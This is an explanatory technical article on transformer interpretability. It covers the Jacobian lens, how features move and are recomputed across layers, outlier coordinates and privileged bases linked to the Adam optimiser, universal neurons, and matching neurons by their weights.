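Gurnee and colleagues therefore introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each coordinate of an output responds to a small change in each coordinate of an input. The method has three steps:

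1. For a given text, compute the Jacobian of the final stream vector with respect to the stream vector at layer ℓ. Do this for the final vector at the same position and at every later position.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts. The result is one matrix J_ℓ for each layer.
3. Replace all the remaining layers with J_ℓ and apply the unembedding as usual: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

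Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ that most promotes a particular token, now or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity. On the Mars question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

The J-lens does not require layer ℓ to share coordinates with the final layer. Suppose we rewrite the activations at layer ℓ as Mh_ℓ and have the following layers undo the change. Murphy and Brostow show that J_ℓ then becomes J_ℓM⁻¹, so J_ℓh_ℓ stays the same. The logit lens would read W_U Mh_ℓ instead of W_U h_ℓ and give a different answer. J-lens vectors change as read directions do, so their dot products with activations are safer to interpret than their angles.

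Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst.

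In the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This twofold difference suggests a smaller gap than Barez and colleagues imply when they describe the two older lenses as largely useless for interventions.

### What the correction at each layer shows

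The need for J_ℓ is evidence that the same direction affects the output differently at different layers. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between its J-lens vector and its logit-lens vector, the direction that promotes the token at the end of the model. The average was near 0 in the first third of the layers, rose to about 0.7 (an angle of about 45°) at around 58% depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers.

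This does not prove that each feature changes its direction, because J_ℓ combines any change of coordinates with the computation that the remaining layers perform. If later layers turn "Mars" into "red", the direction for Mars will promote the word "red" even if every layer represents Mars in the same way.

The near-zero cosines in the early layers are harder to interpret, because none of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens may miss content that is present. To look for a change at the same depth without using the lens, they gave the model inputs that mixed two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From 38% depth onward, it switched abruptly between them, so the processing does change at that depth.

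Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain what the averaging step can hide. An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and they show such differences in four open models. They also prove that the length of the lens's response to a direction v of length 1 is a product of three factors:

|J_ℓ v| = (average strength of the effect) × (consistency across later positions) × (consistency across contexts)

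Suppose a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The direction changes the score in every context, but its average effect is zero, so the J-lens does not show it. The J-lens is therefore better at showing directions whose effect is consistent across contexts, and a concept's absence from the readout is only weak evidence that the layer does not represent it.

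Later layers respond strongly to the directions that the J-lens does find. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions. The write directions of the previous layer's neurons produced no more output than random ones. The test presents each direction without the rest of the activation, so it only approximates the MLP's behaviour on real text.

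### Directions that turn and a stream that grows

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, directly measured how concepts move between layers in 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Oskin fitted a rotation from each layer to the next using activations on ordinary text, and applied it to a set of concept directions not used in the fit. The rotation predicted the concepts' new positions with an R² of 0.93. So in the early and middle layers, the concepts rotate together and keep their arrangement. This differs from the symmetry in which one rotation applies to all layers at once, because here the activations change direction from layer to layer.

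Layers can rotate a concept's direction even though they only add to the residual stream. Suppose a concept starts at (1, 0) and each layer adds a vector at right angles to it, one-fifth of its current length. After one layer the concept is at (1, 0.2), about 11° from where it began, and its cosine with the original direction is 0.98. After eight layers it has turned by about 90° and the cosine is close to 0. A concept's direction can therefore be very similar in neighbouring layers but have almost no similarity between distant ones.

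A similarity score that ignores rotations would miss this movement. Gurnee and colleagues used one such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), to compare the arrangement of J-lens vectors at different layers. CKA depends only on the vectors' similarities to one another. They found a long block of middle layers with similar arrangements, which shows that the relations between words are stable in those layers, but the vectors could still rotate together from one layer to the next.

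In the last layers of Oskin's models, a rotation no longer described the change in the residual stream. The best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38% of the change, and the stream grew to 1.74 times its earlier length, which no rotation can produce. Oskin concludes that these layers add the answer as new content rather than rotating existing content towards the unembedding.

In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov also found that activation norms grow with depth in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Because of normalisation, this growth weakens the effect of everything already in the stream. If the stream becomes 1.74 times as long, an earlier contribution has 57% (1/1.74) of its previous effect on a reading. Later layers must therefore write longer vectors to have the same influence, so the lengths of write directions cannot be compared between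 depths without a correction.

### Skipping and reordering layers

Stopping a model early directly tests whether its layers can stand in for one another. Oskin decoded every layer and recorded the first layer from which the model's final prediction remained the top choice. On average, this was layer 9.2 of 12. At 39% of positions it was the last layer, so skipping that layer would have changed the model's top choice.

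The result depends on training. Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the unembedding's directions, which developers use to let a model stop early. These models matched the ordinary ones on three standard measures of language ability, but their early and middle layers effectively used about 14 dimensions, compared with about 25 in the ordinary models. Training can therefore make intermediate layers readable without an obvious loss of performance, but it changes the representation.

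Oskin did the opposite experiment, inserting a fixed random rotation into the stream between the early and late layers. Seven of eight runs reached normal quality when trained with the rotation in place and a penalty that kept the early layers away from the unembedding's directions. The two halves of these models share coordinates only if we include the rotation. A common space therefore comes from the usual architecture, and a transformer can work without one.

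Balagansky and colleagues used matched features to skip a layer. They encoded the residual stream with one layer's SAE, assigned each feature's activation to its match at the next layer, and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. They report that the output approximates the activations the model would normally compute by running the next layer.

Layers that share coordinates may still not be interchangeable, because one may need what the other writes. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, the directions would still match if the layers were swapped, but the induction heads would run before the previous-token head had written the information they need. Layers can be swapped without changing the computation only if neither reads the other's output. For attention heads, a low composition score is evidence that one does not read the other's output.

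### Matching SAE features between layers

When separate SAEs are trained at different layers, researchers have to match their features afterwards, because the numbering of features in each SAE is arbitrary. Feature 50 at layer 10 has no special relation to feature 50 at layer 11. Crosscoders avoid this matching step by learning one list of features for several layers at once.

SAE Match, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, uses only the SAEs' weights. They applied it to public SAEs for Gemma 2, in which a feature is active only if its encoder reading exceeds a learned threshold θ. The procedure is as follows:

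1. Divide each feature's encoder direction and encoder bias by θ, and multiply its decoder direction by θ. All thresholds become 1 and the SAE's output stays the same. This is the rescaling symmetry of the toy network again.
2. Calculate the squared distance between each feature at one layer and each feature at the next, using both the encoder and decoder directions.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

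The squared distance between two decoder directions u and v of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so minimising it is the same as maximising their cosine similarity. Step 1 gives the directions different lengths, which reflect the growth of the residual stream with depth. Balagansky and colleagues found that using these lengths improved the matches. Matching on decoder directions alone worked about as well as matching on encoder and decoder directions together, but matching on encoder directions alone worked poorly.

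To judge the matches, they asked a language model to compare written descriptions of the paired features. They followed 100 features through 16 layers, which required about 1,600 comparisons. Almost no pairs in the early layers were labeled "same", and the share began to rise only after layer 10. The probability that paired features were active together followed a similar pattern but did not drop to zero, so the early matches still had some predictive value.

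The SAEs may be part of the cause. Balagansky and colleagues note that the number of active features varies widely between the SAEs of the early layers, and that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. The one-to-one rule is also a problem because it assigns a partner to every feature, even those with no counterpart at the next layer. The pairs with large distances often contained such features.

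*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* drops the one-to-one rule and works backwards. It takes a feature in the stream after a layer and finds the highest cosine between its decoder direction and those of three other SAEs. One SAE describes the stream before the layer, one the MLP's output and one the attention output. The pattern of high and low values suggests where the feature came from:

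| Best match in the earlier stream | Best match in the MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the earlier stream |
| High | High | Carried over and processed by the layer |
| Low | High | Created by the layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by cosine |

The threshold for a high value differs from layer to layer. Repeating the procedure produces a chain that leads back through the model's earlier layers. The procedure takes short steps because features change too much to be matched directly across distant layers. SAE Match is also limited by distance, since its chains of matches become less accurate as they get longer.

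The comparison requires SAEs that describe vectors in the same coordinates. The public attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B describe a 2,048-entry vector inside the attention layer, before the output matrix, but the stream has 2,304 entries. The researchers therefore had to train new SAEs on the attention output as it enters the stream.

Among about 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.08 with it. The baseline for real features is higher because they do not spread evenly over all dimensions, but a cosine of 0.7 is still strong evidence that two features write in related directions.

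The same study checked its matches against activations on four sets of text. For each active feature, it recorded which of the feature's best matches were also active. Features that were active together with only their MLP match tended to have a high cosine with that match and a low one with their match in the earlier stream, as expected from the table. From about layer 16 of 26, a growing share of features had an active match only in the earlier stream.

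The researchers then removed a feature's active match from the model and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the match with the highest cosine switched the feature off far more often than removing one picked at random from the top five. The cosine ranking therefore contains some causal information.

### Causes that decoder cosine misses

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* measures causal effects first, then checks how many of them cosine similarity would have found. It studied groups of three features at one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each group has one feature in the stream before the layer, one in the MLP's output, and a target feature in the stream after the layer. The researchers removed the MLP feature's contribution wherever the first two features were both active. They called the effect strong if the target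 changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate groups, 38,125 showed a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier stream feature nor the MLP feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. In 62.1%, neither reached even 0.4.

Among groups where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. A high cosine is therefore a useful sign of a direct connection, but a low cosine is poor evidence against one.

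The failure was less severe in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, where 53.6% of the strong effects had both cosines below 0.7, and a list of the highest cosines between MLP features and targets recovered 68.2% of the strong effects. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked groups, so these percentages do not describe the whole layer.

The 88% figure is also not an error rate for matching persistent features, because the experiment measures changes that the MLP causes. A feature that the skip connection carries past the MLP unaltered would not count as a strong effect. The study is evidence against using cosine similarity to find what produces a feature, but weaker evidence against using it to follow a feature that already exists.

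The experiment itself suggests a better quantity to calculate from the weights. Removing an MLP feature subtracts its decoder direction d, multiplied by its activation z, from the stream. If the target's encoder direction is e, its reading changes by

z(e·d)

Virtual weights pair the source feature's write direction with the target feature's read direction. Decoder cosine instead uses the target's write direction, which can differ greatly from its read direction. Pairing write and read directions is only a first step, because the target's threshold or competition with other features can determine whether it becomes active.

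### Persistent and recomputed features

When features at two layers are similar, the skip connection may have carried the earlier feature forward, or a later component may have written the same feature again. Either way, the two features can have a high decoder cosine and be active on the same text, so cosine and co-activation cannot distinguish the two cases.

A more informative test splits the later feature's reading into its sources. If e is its encoder direction, then apart from a constant,

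e·h_after = e·h_before + e·attention + e·MLP

Suppose the reading is 3. If the three terms are 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the feature was already in the stream. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, the MLP wrote most of it. The Pythia study used a version of this test, encoding the stream with and without the MLP's output.

A natural next step is to remove the earlier feature, but the result can be ambiguous. The later feature may switch off because the skip connection no longer carries it, or because a component that would have rewritten it has lost its input. Such dependence seems common. In the Pythia study, removing a stream feature strongly changed the associated MLP feature in 3,765 of 4,096 pairs, although the researchers had selected the highest-ranked pairs.

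Holding the later components' outputs at their original values resolves the ambiguity, because these components can no longer respond to the removal:

| Test | If the feature persists | If a later layer recomputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare decoder directions | High cosine | Often high cosine |
| Check co-activation | Active together | Often active together |
| Leave out the later layers' outputs | Stays active | Switches off |
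| Remove the earlier feature, with later outputs fixed | Switches off | Stays active |
| Remove the earlier feature, with later layers free to respond | Switches off, unless a later layer restores it | Switches off only if the later layer depends on it |

Features can also fall between the two cases, with part of the reading carried over and part of it new. This may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Oskin found mostly new content in the last layers, while the feature-flow study found that features there increasingly had active matches only in the earlier stream. The studies used different models and measures. If a layer adds a long vector that strengthens a few existing features, Oskin's measure would count it as new content, while the flow graph would show continuity.

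Gurnee and colleagues found recomputation by blocking it. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's vector with another item's. They did this separately for a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and for the rest of the vector.

Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The researchers then repeated the second swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, and the success rate fell to zero. So the remainder had influenced the answer only because later layers used it to write the new item into the J-lens directions.

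## When individual coordinates carry meaning

The comparisons so far used directions, because a rotation can mix the coordinates of the residual stream without changing what the model computes. In trained models, though, a few coordinates hold values many times larger than the rest. This should not happen if coordinates are no more special than other directions, so something in the architecture or the training must treat the axes differently.

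### What makes a basis privileged

Suppose we train a model many times from different seeds and record the activations h at one layer. The basis, or set of coordinate axes, is unprivileged if the rotated activations Qh have the same distribution over these runs as h for every rotation Q. Otherwise, the basis is privileged. The axes of a privileged basis differ statistically from other directions, but they don't necessarily represent anything a person would recognise.

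A direction can matter to a model's function without making the basis privileged. Guda, for example, uses "privileged" for the geometry around the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts. If we rotate the whole model, that direction rotates with it, so it does not favour any particular coordinates.

The hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, relu maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0), and rotating that by 45° counterclockwise gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which relu leaves unchanged. The order of the two steps matters, so the neighbouring weight matrices cannot absorb a rotation of the neurons.

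No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so a privileged basis there must come from something else. It could come from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, or from the data or the task. A later section covers a theorem on how hard tasks align a network's axes. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), a study of the language model BERT, links unusually large coordinates to how often words occur in the training data. Word frequency could explain why a model needs a large component, but not why that component lies along an axis, because rotating the stream does not change how often words occur.

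### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

If features had random directions, even a strong feature would spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a vector of length 1 would typically have entries with magnitudes of about 1/√1280, or 0.03.

After Tim Dettmers reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for such coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a test on 131,072 tokens, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced outliers, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

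To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which shows how heavily a set of numbers is weighted towards extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

Here x runs over the coordinates of one activation vector, and μ is their mean. Elhage and colleagues averaged the result over many tokens. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to outliers. For example, 1,280 values from a standard normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3, but replacing one of them with 20 raises it to about 74.

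An unprivileged basis should also give a kurtosis of about 3, for the following reasons:

1. Without a privileged basis, each feature has a random direction.
2. We can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the vector. Its coordinates therefore behave like normal samples.
3. An activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

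The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation preserved all lengths and angles, so the extreme values came from the activations' alignment with the axes.

A kurtosis above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If a third of a vector's coordinates are 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and the rest are 0, its kurtosis is exactly 3, even though such a regular pattern would almost never come from random directions. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis could also give a kurtosis of 3 if the strengths of the features were normally distributed, but they consider this unlikely because many features are absent from most inputs.

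### Tests of normalisation and number precision

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the extreme activations, since its mean subtraction and separate gain for each coordinate depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector and so doesn't depend on the axes. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more extreme.

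Limited number precision was another possible explanation. Computers round more severely when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from putting large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of a trained model. Its loss stayed at about 3.02, changing much less than it does between random seeds.

Rounding gradients during training could still matter, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. The first model used the same rotation for every read and its inverse for every write, while the second used a different rotation for each read and each write.

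| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis after the rotation, as the MLP reads the stream |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3, as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The shared rotation separates the coordinates of the stream from those of the weights, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates of the weights. We should expect this if the outliers come from how training updates the weights, because the layers of this model receive the same kind of input as they would without the rotation. With independent rotations, the layers share no axes, and the outliers almost disappeared. A single layer therefore has only a small effect, and large outliers require many layers that use the same coordinates.

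Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need a privileged basis in its stream to train well. Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam, the optimiser they used, was the most likely cause of the privileged basis. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not rule out an unknown mechanism.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights w in the direction opposite to the gradient g, with a step size η:

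w ← w − ηg

Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, separately for each weight:

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps, which speeds up training but makes the update depend on the coordinates.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (3, 1), SGD moves along (3, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves along (1, 1), about 27° away. If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the direction of the gradient itself.

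*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that rotating the problem rotates the path of SGD in the same way. Adam's path follows reorderings of the coordinates, but not rotations in general. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) adds that Adam's path also follows sign changes. In the example, swapping the coordinates and flipping one sign turns the gradient (3, 1) into (−1, 3), and Adam's first step changes in the same way, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). This happens because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, which removes signs and treats every coordinate alike but does not commute with a rotation that mixes coordinates.

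Singh tested this on small transformers that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 47. Each test used two copies of a network. In one copy, Singh rotated the query and key matrices of every head together, which leaves the attention scores unchanged, so both copies started with the same function. They then trained on the same data in the same order.

With Adam, the rotated copies diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the difference between their products W_QᵀW_K was 56% of the size of the product. With SGD, the rotated copies stayed as close as rounding errors allowed. So did copies trained with a version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number, which suggests that Adam's separate scaling of each weight causes the divergence.

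Adam's dependence on the axes is also part of why it works well. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) left the network unchanged but ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for a transformer that classifies images. When the rotation mixed only weights leading into the same neuron, it did not slow training. These results are consistent with the normal training of Elhage and colleagues' rotated models, because those rotations acted only on the stream and never mixed weights from different layers.

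Adam performs worse when the parameter space is randomly rotated, but the standard axes are not the best ones for it either. Maes and colleagues found that Adam trained GPT-2 faster in coordinates computed from the gradient's singular vectors, which they updated every 200 steps.

The choice of axes can also affect what a model learns. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) studied digit data that also contained a misleading cue. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, went from doing better than L2 to doing worse when the cue was spread over many input coordinates. A form of SGD gave the same results in either basis. Spreading the cue no longer hurt performance when the cue was twice as strong.

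### Replacing the optimiser

The most direct test of the Adam hypothesis is to train the same model with another optimiser. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *From Attention to Activation*. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back.

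| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales each weight's step, without averaging gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (averages gradients) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities can't be compared fairly. OrthoAdam provides the clearest evidence because it scales each axis separately, as Adam does, but uses different axes and performs nearly as well.

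Kaul and colleagues also changed the architecture of these five models by removing bias terms, using a single gain in normalisation, and modifying the softmax so that a head could attend to nothing. When they kept OrthoAdam but restored a separate gain for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose to 381 with RMSNorm and 188 with LayerNorm, so Adam is not the only possible source of outliers. Elhage and colleagues had still found outliers after removing the separate gains and keeping Adam. Their result shows that outliers can form without those gains, but it does not rule out that the gains have an effect.

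Restoring the ordinary softmax also raised the kurtosis, to 323. In longer runs with a model of the same size, most of this effect was at the first token, where the kurtosis averaged 446, compared with 20 at later positions. Heads with nothing useful to attend to often attend to the first token, which may explain why it has unusual activations. It is less clear why these activations line up with the axes, since attention scores do not depend on the choice of coordinates for the stream.

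He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that optimiser and architecture interact. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over many inputs, so its minimum is 1 and its values can't be compared with those above. An ordinary model with 125 million parameters scored between 26 and 61 with different settings of AdamW, and 5.1 with SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in a rotated basis that it learns from the gradients. Removing the usual normalisation layers gave scores between 3.6 and 12 with AdamW, and 1.2 with SOAP.

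Removing only the learned gains did not reduce the outliers. He et al. found the highest kurtosis in a model whose normalisation had no learned parameters. Their results suggest that extreme outliers come from normalisation combined with an optimiser that scales each weight separately. A smaller learning rate also reduced the outliers, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's scaling less uneven.

Muon is a newer optimiser that avoids scaling each weight separately. It writes the gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and uses UVᵀ as the direction of the step. If we multiply the gradient by a rotation Q, the step becomes UVᵀQ, so it rotates in the same way. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested it on models with 1.4 billion parameters. They report excess kurtosis, which is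 kurtosis minus 3:

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, a single gain, and extra matrices that mix the embedding coordinates | 0.04 |

Using Adam only for the embeddings preserved most of the effect. Training the whole model with Muon still left large outliers, so changing the optimiser was not enough in a model of this size. The full combination produced no outliers in a one-trillion-token training run and added only about 2% to the training time.

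Shampoo is another optimiser that passes Singh's rotation test, but the evidence on whether it reduces outliers is mixed. He et al. found that a close relative of Shampoo greatly reduced them. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos et al., 2025) compared six optimisers and found the largest outliers with Shampoo and the smallest with Muon. It measured the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median near the end of the model, whereas He et al. looked at many layers and observed that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the last ones. The architectures also differed, and neither study shows which difference explains the conflict.

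### What the outliers do

Elhage and colleagues regarded the alignment with the axes as a side effect of training. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers have a function, because normalisation lets one large coordinate shrink all the others.

For example, RMSNorm without gains leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. If the last coordinate grows to 7, the first three shrink to 0.28 after normalisation. A small gain can then shrink the large coordinate too. Qiu and colleagues found gains as small as 0.006 on outlier coordinates, compared with an average of about 1. With that gain, the last coordinate in the example becomes 0.01, so the outlier reduces the other coordinates while contributing almost nothing itself.

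They tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters. Limiting all values in the stream to at most 100 made training fail, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately removed most of the outliers, but raised the loss by 0.259. In a model that already had gated attention, they added a small gate that could rescale the normalised vector directly. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly. This supports their explanation, since the model relied less on outliers once it had another way to rescale.

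The two views are compatible if we separate an outlier's size from its direction. Rescaling requires a large component in the stream, but that component could point in any direction, because a vector's length does not depend on the choice of axes. The optimiser and the separate gains can explain why it lies along an axis. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues fit this account, because a large component spread evenly over many coordinates would not show up in the kurtosis.

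Outlier coordinates are poor candidates for ordinary features. Qiu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, coordinate 1423 has large values for most tokens, whatever the text. Two activations can have a high cosine similarity mainly because both contain the same outlier.

### Why neuron 57 has no fixed counterpart

Even if the neurons of an MLP form a privileged basis, we can't match neuron 57 in one model with neuron 57 in another just because they share an index. A privileged basis fixes the set of axes but not their order. As the toy network showed, we can reorder the neurons without changing the function. Adam's updates don't depend on the order either, so if we draw every neuron's initial weights from the same distribution, as is usual, all orders are equally likely.

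Each MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. Suppose a second model had exact copies of the neurons in one of these layers, but in random order. The copy of neuron 57 would have a 1 in 3,072 chance of also being number 57, and on average only one neuron in the layer would keep its number.

Outlier coordinates in the residual stream can also differ between training runs, even in number. *BERT Busters* (2021) trained its own copy of BERT-medium and found one clear outlier coordinate, while the published model had two. Differences in the training data may have contributed.

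A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's numbering of coordinates, but separately trained models don't share one. A privileged basis still narrows the search for a map between them. A general rotation of 3,072 coordinates has about 4.7 million free parameters, while matching neurons only requires choosing a partner for each one.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

We can look for matching neurons in two models by running both on the same text and correlating each neuron's activations in one with those of every neuron in the other. The best of thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so we need a baseline. One option is to apply a random rotation to the second model's activations and search again. The rotation preserves their information, so if the original neurons match better, the two models' individual neurons must have something in common.

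Li and others compared image classifiers neuron by neuron in 2015, and found that some features recurred reliably in separately trained networks while others did not. In 2024, Gurnee and others did the same with language models trained from five seeds, and classified only 1–5% of neurons as universal, meaning that they had close counterparts across the models. Khosla and others reported that year that image and sound networks consistently favour certain axes, so the networks match more closely than they would if their representations agreed only up to a rotation.

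*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones. Removing universal neurons significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Universal neurons therefore contribute to the models' predictions, but this does not show that neurons without a counterpart matter less.

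The low share of universal neurons is compatible with a privileged basis. The axes are special in every model, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Two models could therefore learn many of the same features but combine them differently in their neurons, leaving few close matches between individual neurons.

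## Comparing the weights of two models

Researchers found universal neurons by comparing activations. We can also match neurons by their weights, then test the match by averaging the two models' weights. If matched neurons have roughly the same function, the averaged model should still work. Models trained from different seeds need their neurons aligned before averaging, but models trained from a common parent model often don't.

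### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture, and let L be the loss, the average error that training tries to reduce. The weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B lie on the straight line between the models, and λ = 0.5 gives their plain average. The loss barrier compares the highest loss on this line with the average loss of its two ends:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

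Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. For a language model, a barrier of b multiplies the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by eᵇ. A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20%, and a barrier of 1.53 makes it 4.6 times as high.

The toy twins show how a barrier can arise between two copies of the same function. Both return 6 for the input (1, 3). Averaging their weights gives a network with hidden neurons (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5) and output weights 1.75 and 3.5, which returns 12.25 for the same input. Both of its neurons weight the inputs in the ratio 1:2, so its output depends only on x₁ + 2x₂. If we swap the twin's neurons before averaging, the result is 6.75. If we also undo the rescaling, the two networks are identical and their average returns 6.

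### Matching neurons by their weights

Entezari and others conjectured in 2021 that we can reorder the neurons of most networks trained with SGD so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They observed that the barriers between separately trained networks resemble those between a network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) object in *Git Re-Basin* that we would see the same resemblance if every pair of solutions had a barrier that no reordering could remove. Testing the conjecture directly requires finding an order that removes the barrier, and a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders.

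Their weight-matching algorithm looks for the order of model B's neurons that brings its weights closest to model A's. Reordering does not change the total size of the weights, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of θ_A and the reordered θ_B. The layers depend on one another, because moving a neuron changes a row of one weight matrix and a column of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, so they solve it one layer at a time:

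1. Start with model B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all other layers fixed. For every neuron i of model A and neuron j of model B, compute a score: score(i, j) = (input weights of i)·(input weights of j) + (output weights of i)·(output weights of j).
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.
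4. Reorder the layer accordingly and move on to another one. Repeat until no layer changes.

No step can lower the total score, and the number of orders is finite, so the algorithm always stops. But it may stop at an order that is not the best overall.

The toy twins show why step 3 pairs all neurons at once:

| | Twin, neuron 1 | Twin, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First network, neuron 1 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
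| First network, neuron 2 | 2.5 | 6 |

Both neurons of the first network have their highest score with the twin's neuron 2, which has a large output weight. Matching each neuron separately would therefore use neuron 2 twice. The assignment instead maximizes the total score over the two possible pairings, which are 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 and 18.5 + 2.5 = 21. The second is larger and is the correct pairing.

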